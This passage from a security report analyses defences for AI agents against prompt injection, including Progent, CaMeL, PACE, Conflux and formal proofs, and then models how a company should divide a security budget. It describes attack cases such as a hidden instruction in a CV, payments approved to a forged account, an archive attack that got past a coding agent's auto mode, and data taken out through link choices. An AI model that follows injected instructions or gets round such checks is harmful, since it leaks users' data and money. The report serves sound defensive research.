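| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program first, as in CaMeL | Change contents that no policy protects |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's text after choosing an action | Influence that first choice |

In the recruiter example, the map-reduce design would score each CV separately, so a hidden instruction in one could still raise that candidate's score but couldn't lower another's. None of these designs protects the model's judgement of the text it reads, and CaMeL explicitly excludes this from its goals. An agent that only writes summaries can therefore pass every test of its actions and still give its owner a misleading summary.

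### Tests and proofs from 2026

Most of the evidence for defences outside the model came from tests with fixed attacks, which had also made filters look strong. Narisetty and colleagues raised this objection in June 2026 and then tested Progent, an authoriser that checks each tool call against permissions, with an adaptive attack. They aimed the attack at Progent's weakest part, a model that updates those permissions.

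Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. The disguise meant to fool the permissions model may also have made the agent less likely to obey, so the 2.6% figure could reflect a weak attack. The test used one small model and one attack template. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

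*AutoDojo* gives some independent support. On one model, five defences nearly stopped the fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacker weakened all of them except Progent. Neither test used attackers as strong as those of Nasr and colleagues, though. In the compaction experiments, a modified version of Progent also approved payments to a forged account because it treated a stranger's text as the user's.

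Mathematical proofs can cover attacks that no one has tried. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved a property called noninterference for every program in it, including programs that a model writes as it runs. Roughly, if two runs differ only in data that some result shouldn't depend on, the result has the same probability distribution in both. The proof, which was verified by the proof checker Lean, does not cover what an observer could learn from a program that never finishes.

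An agent written in this language completed 75% of the banking tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attempts across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent could follow the replaced file because the language lets a program deliberately mark untrusted data as trusted. Removing that option blocks the attack, but it cut completion from 75% to 62.5% with one model. Labelling data as trusted or untrusted can't resolve such a case, because the user did tell the agent to do what the file says.

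Garby and colleagues also found that in 97 of the benchmark's 144 pairs of tasks and attacks, the attack needs a tool or file that the user's task would never need, so planning before reading is nearly enough to defeat it. High scores on this benchmark are therefore weaker evidence that the labels work than they appear to be.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses a different definition of security, under which an agent is secure if it leaks no more than an identical agent whose model never obeys strangers. This definition allows for agents that disclose some private data on purpose, such as an assistant that tells callers when its owner is free. It comes from research on speculative execution, where researchers compare a processor that executes instructions speculatively with one that doesn't.

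Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, software permanently removes every tool an injection could use. Removing the tools just before the agent reads a secret isn't always enough, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single action and that the attacker sees messages but not their timing. It doesn't cover poisoned tools, side channels, groups of agents or damage that leaks nothing. An agent that has to answer an email after reading it can't work this way.

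*Conflux* proposes software that records everyone whose text influenced an agent's action and allows the action only if all of them have permission to take it. If Ava asks an agent to update a customer record from Ben's report, both must have permission to update that record. The rule uses the company's existing permissions and doesn't rely on the model's judgement. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that it prevents anyone from gaining rights through the agent, provided the record of who influenced what is complete. They make no claim about usefulness. Like the earlier proposal to reduce a model's privileges to a stranger's, the rule would stop the recruiter's model from scoring CVs.

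*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call immediately before it runs, because inspecting a tool in advance can miss the danger. For example, two email skills can have identical code but different English instructions, one to send a fixed template and the other to send a password. PACE traces where each part of a proposed call came from and checks the call's effects against the user's request. Across eight benchmarks, it had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14, and it reduced usefulness by at most three percentage points.

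That is a much better trade-off than FIDES had in 2025, but the proofs don't cover the version that scored well, because that version can restore a call that one of its checks has blocked. An adaptive search failed on all 30 targets, which is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10%.

### Would they stop a class nobody knew about?

By this report's count, no new class of attack on AI has appeared since 2022, so nobody has been able to test a defence built since then against one. Attacks the designers didn't foresee are the nearest substitute, and Willison records two useful cases.

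Anthropic's coding agent has an "auto mode", in which a model approves or blocks each action. In tests that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded. In August, Johann Rehberger published an attack that he says works 80% of the time and contains no injected instructions. The agent unpacks a downloaded archive, and ordinary code then loads a malicious file from it. In a few runs, auto mode blocked the agent's attempt to stop the malicious program. Rehberger recommends running such agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, which would limit the damage from this attack and from others that nobody has described.

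In the second case, a fixed rule let Claude's web tool open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so no injected instruction, however worded, could put private data into a new address. But the rule made an exception for links on pages the tool had already opened. Ayush Paul used that exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer through the agent's choice of links. Anthropic then removed the exception.

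The test can be applied to prompt injection using much older defences. Biba published a rule in 1977 under which a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level and can't change anything above it. The 1972 US Air Force study that warned about buffer overflows also proposed a small, tamper-proof checker for every access. Narisetty and colleagues treat CaMeL, FIDES and Progent as modern forms of these ideas. If companies had built their first agents on Biba's rule, it would have limited the actions an injection could cause before anyone had discovered prompt injection. But this is hindsight, and a strict version of the rule would have ruled out many of the tasks people wanted agents for.

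The same checks apply to attacks on memory if the software saves each note with its untrusted label, even when the agent reads the note a month later. PACE records a separate origin for each memory. If the software saves only the text, the protection is lost, much as it was in the compaction experiments. A system from 2025 could therefore have contained the memory attacks of 2026, but only if its developers had made it store the labels.

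Poisoning is harder to contain because most of these systems trust the model that makes the plan, as Costa and colleagues state explicitly. If that model is poisoned, it can write a harmful plan from an innocent request, and the system treats its choices as the user's. *Conflux* doesn't trust the model at all, so it would at least limit the damage to actions the user is allowed to take. A poisoned second model without tools can return only false values, which the checks treat as untrusted. Differential privacy, built to stop leaks of training data, also helps against planted examples, though its protection weakens as an attacker plants more.

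Evasion has the weakest defences. Nasr and colleagues note that researchers have regularly broken published defences with variants of simple, known attacks. Training image models on the most damaging alterations found during training helps, but it protects only against the kinds of alteration searched for. Limits outside the model can still reduce the harm if they don't rely on the judgement that the attacker has corrupted. If a car misreads a stop sign, a label saying that the sign came from a stranger won't help, but a separate sensor that triggers the brakes for crossing traffic could still prevent a crash.

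## How to divide a defence budget when the next class is unknown

A company that runs AI agents has to divide its security budget among defences against particular attacks, containment that limits the damage from any attack, the search for new attacks, and response when an attack happens. Forecasts can guide that division if the company considers each probability alongside the cost of the defence and the size of the loss. The amounts in the worked examples below are illustrative.

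### When a defence pays

Let *C* be the yearly cost of a defence, *L* the loss from an attack without it, *r* the share of that loss it prevents and *p* the yearly chance of the attack. The defence saves *p* × *r* × *L* a year on average, so it pays when

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

Suppose a defence costs $2 million a year and would prevent 80% of the $20 million loss from an attack. It breaks even if the chance of that attack in a given year is 2 / (0.8 × 20), or 12.5%.

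Two defences might each cost $2 million. One works against a single class of attack, which has a 10% chance of hitting the company this year. It prevents 80% of a $20 million loss, so on average it saves 0.8 × 20 × 0.10, or $1.6 million, which is less than it costs. The other is general containment, such as narrow permissions and spending limits. It prevents only 30% of the loss, but it applies to any new class. At the 49% chance worked out earlier from invented figures, it saves an average of 0.3 × 20 × 0.49, or $2.94 million.

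Small changes can reverse the ranking or make both defences a poor buy.

| Change to the example | Specific defence saves | Containment saves | Better buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.6m | $2.94m | Containment |
| The specific attack has a 20% chance | $3.2m | $2.94m | Specific defence |
| Containment prevents only 15% of the loss | $1.6m | $1.47m | Neither pays |
| A new class has a 27% chance, as in the AI record | $1.6m | $1.62m | Neither pays |
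| The same 27%, and containment also limits the specific attack | $1.6m | $2.22m | Containment |

Even 27% overstates a company's risk, because it is the chance that somebody demonstrates a new class anywhere, and a company loses money only if attackers then use that class against it. Criminals, for example, took more than three years to adopt prompt injection. Containment at this price pays for itself if the yearly chances of all the $20 million attacks it limits add up to more than about 33%. For most companies, known attacks will account for most of that total.

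The savings also overlap. Once containment has cut the loss to $14 million, the specific defence saves only 0.8 × 14 × 0.10, or $1.12 million. A company should therefore recalculate the savings from the remaining defences after each purchase.

### How much to spend in total

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend on protecting one set of information. Let *v* be the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, and *M* the loss from a success multiplied by the chance of an attempt. The expected loss is then *v* × *M*. If spending *z* lowers the chance of success to *S*(*z*), the net benefit is

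(*v* − *S*(*z*)) × *M* − *z*

The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly a dollar. One of the curves they considered is

*S*(*z*) = *v* / (*αz* + 1)

where *α* measures how much protection a dollar buys. Take *v* = 1, *M* = $400,000 and *α* = 0.00001. The first $100,000 halves the chance of a successful attack and saves $200,000. Another $100,000 would cut the chance only to a third and save about $67,000, so the company should stop at $100,000, a quarter of its expected loss.

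For the two families of curves that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best amount to spend on protecting information is always below 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In one family it can be zero for information that is very easy to attack, because a modest sum barely reduces the expected loss. A company does better to spend where the money reduces the loss most, which may not be where it is most vulnerable.

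The Better Business Bureau recommends the 37% figure to small companies, according to the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, where Gordon and Loeb developed the model. But the ceiling depends on the shape of the curve. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs curves that meet all the original conditions and justify spending close to 50%. Loosening one technical condition raises that to nearly 100%.

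Some class-level defences are meant to remove a threat completely for a fixed sum, which is the case Willemson started from. Spending above the 37% ceiling can also be justified for the defence in the break-even example, which prevents only 80% of the loss. If the specific attack has a 13% chance, the expected loss is $2.6 million. The $2 million defence costs 77% of that but is still worth buying, because it prevents $2.08 million of the loss. The ceiling doesn't hold here because Gordon and Loeb assume a company can buy security in small amounts with no fixed cost, and this defence has to be bought whole. The ceiling is grounds for questioning a large budget, but not a good reason to reject a defence that would end a class of attack.

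### When waiting is rational

The "iterated weakest link" model of Böhme and Moore (2010) covers a defender who can wait, see which attacks happen and then respond. The defender faces 25 possible attacks and can buy a defence against each. In every round, the attacker uses the cheapest attack the defender has not blocked, if it is profitable. The attacker knows what each attack costs, but the defender has only estimates. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000.

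| Defender's uncertainty | Defences bought with one chance to buy | Rounds attacked | Defences bought at the start with later chances | Rounds attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At an uncertainty of 1, a defender who can wait suffers more attacks than one who can't, but earns a higher return on security spending (52.8% compared with 31.2%) because they buy fewer unnecessary defences. At an uncertainty of 4 or more, a defender who can't wait has so little idea where to spend that buying nothing is best. One who can wait still buys a few defences, then uses the attacks that follow to decide what else to buy.

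British banks went through something similar when they introduced PINs for card payments. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected, but moved to foreign cash machines and online payments faster than they had forecast. Many then gave customers PIN readers for online payments.

Waiting also makes information valuable, so even a company that mostly waits has a reason to pay for some searching. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work done before release, which reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. In Böhme and Moore's figures, cutting uncertainty from 8 to 4 lowers average attack losses from about $8,200 to $3,900 a round, not counting the cost of four more initial defences.

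### Where waiting fails

All 25 attacks in the model are known, and each has a defence for sale. Neither is true of a new class. Most classes in the AI record still have no class-level defence, so a company that waits may learn exactly which attack works and still have no defence to buy. It can then only switch off the affected feature or restrict what the feature can do.

The model also assumes that the defender survives each loss and plays again. But stolen medical records can't be made private again, and in a Better Business Bureau report half of small businesses said they could stay profitable for only a month after losing essential data. If one successful attack in ten put a company out of business, a company successfully attacked in 32.7% of rounds would have a 72% chance of surviving ten rounds, compared with 94% for one successfully attacked in 6.1%. The return on security spending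 doesn't account for this risk, and Gordon and Loeb's model also excludes catastrophic losses.

Böhme and Moore count only the defender's losses. They acknowledge that waiting can be right for a company but wrong for the public, because customers bear part of the harm.

Finally, the defender has to close each hole before many more attackers exploit it. Researchers have measured how often defenders manage this for ordinary flaws.

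### How fast defenders patch

*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) tracked 1,593 flaws in ten popular Windows programs on 8.4 million computers over five years. The median time to patch half of the vulnerable computers was 45 days, or 18 days for those belonging to security analysts. When an exploit came out, the median share of vulnerable computers already patched was at most 14%. Chrome did best and was the only program that updated itself automatically in every version studied.

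In Verizon's latest annual report on data breaches, which covers the year to October 2025, the comparable figure is a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The 13,000 organisations in the report fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38%. The 43 days is close to Nappa and colleagues' 45 mostly by coincidence, because they timed patches across millions of separate computers, while Verizon looked at organisations.

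Other recent figures vary widely:

- Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives a median of nine days from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing it.
- Unit 42 cites an industry average of 55 days to deploy a patch.
- Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days for flaws under attack.

Much of the difference between these figures probably comes from where each count starts and stops, so a company should measure its own patching time instead of relying on an average from elsewhere. Qualys, where Abbasi works, and Unit 42's parent company also sell products meant to close the gap.

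Abbasi attributes the decline to work that grew while the effort held steady. Cases of known-exploited flaws on the machines Qualys monitors rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. After 28 days, 35% were still open, compared with 27% a year earlier. If Abbasi is right, hiring a few more people to patch by hand won't help much.

*High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that attackers exploit high-severity flaws in an average of three days. If a company patches at a steady rate with a median of 43 days, it has patched about 5% of its machines by day three. With a median of nine days, it has patched about 21%. Either way, a company that reacts by patching still has most of its machines exposed when the attacks begin.

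Exploits sometimes arrive before there is a patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article from the venture capital firm a16z, describe a campaign in which one person's agents attacked print-management servers through two flaws disclosed four days earlier. The agents broke into 395 organisations, including eleven in the first 26 seconds of the main attack. They ran on a cheap model that anyone can download.

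Most flaws never attract an attacker, though. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) puts the exploited share of flaws found by AI at 1%. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) counts 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, when monthly disclosures ranged from about 5,000 to more than 10,000. Waiting is still reasonable for the great majority of flaws, but a company can't be sure in advance which ones.

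Defenders have so far had more time to respond to new classes of attack than to new flaws in old classes. The median lag before exploitation in the AI record is about six months, though that rests on four cases. A company can reasonably wait for a new class to appear before defending against it if the company could recover from the losses and can disable or restrict the affected feature within days. To be able to do that, it has to budget beforehand for keeping a list of what each agent can reach and for practising the shutdown.

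### A review every three months

A company whose agents handle money and private data might start with 40% of its budget for containment, 25% for specific defences, 15% for response and 10% for search. It might keep the other 10% in reserve, because waiting helps a defender only if there is money left to spend in later rounds. These shares are a judgement, and a company that could not survive one bad attack should put more into containment.

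| Observation | Move money to | Take it from |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own chance of suffering a named attack passes break-even | A specific defence | Reserve |
| An adaptive attack gets through a specific defence | Containment | That defence |
| A class-level defence becomes available | That defence | Filters and repairs for the same class |
| Attackers exploit flaws faster than the company patches them | Containment and automatic updates | Manual patching |
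| Somebody demonstrates a new class that affects the company | Response, then containment | Reserve |
| A stranger's input causes a fault that no known class explains | Search | Specific defences with the lowest savings |
| Search finds flaws faster than staff can repair them | Repair | Search |
| A practice shutdown takes longer than a day | Response | Search |

Most of these changes follow from the break-even rule. If a test shows that a defence prevents 20% of losses instead of 80%, its break-even chance rises from 12.5% to 50%, and few named attacks are that likely. Before applying the rule, a company needs to convert a worldwide forecast into its own chance of being hit. An outbreak of a prompt worm inside one company might raise the chance of a wider outbreak in 2027 to 40%, but a company with a one in ten chance of infection in such an outbreak should use 4%.

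A defence budget should change very little in response to some kinds of news. The number of flaws disclosed each month is a poor guide to losses, and a worse one than the number that attackers exploit. Reports of AI-run attacks also need to be compared with the total number of incidents. According to Townsend, AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents that the security company Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026.

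Whoever moves the money should write down the reason, the probability they relied on and the result they expect by a fixed date. If a company spends more on containment because it sees a 40% chance of a new class of attack within the year, it can calculate the forecast's Brier score at the end of the year. It can also check whether containment reduced losses from the attacks that happened, which will usually give an answer sooner.
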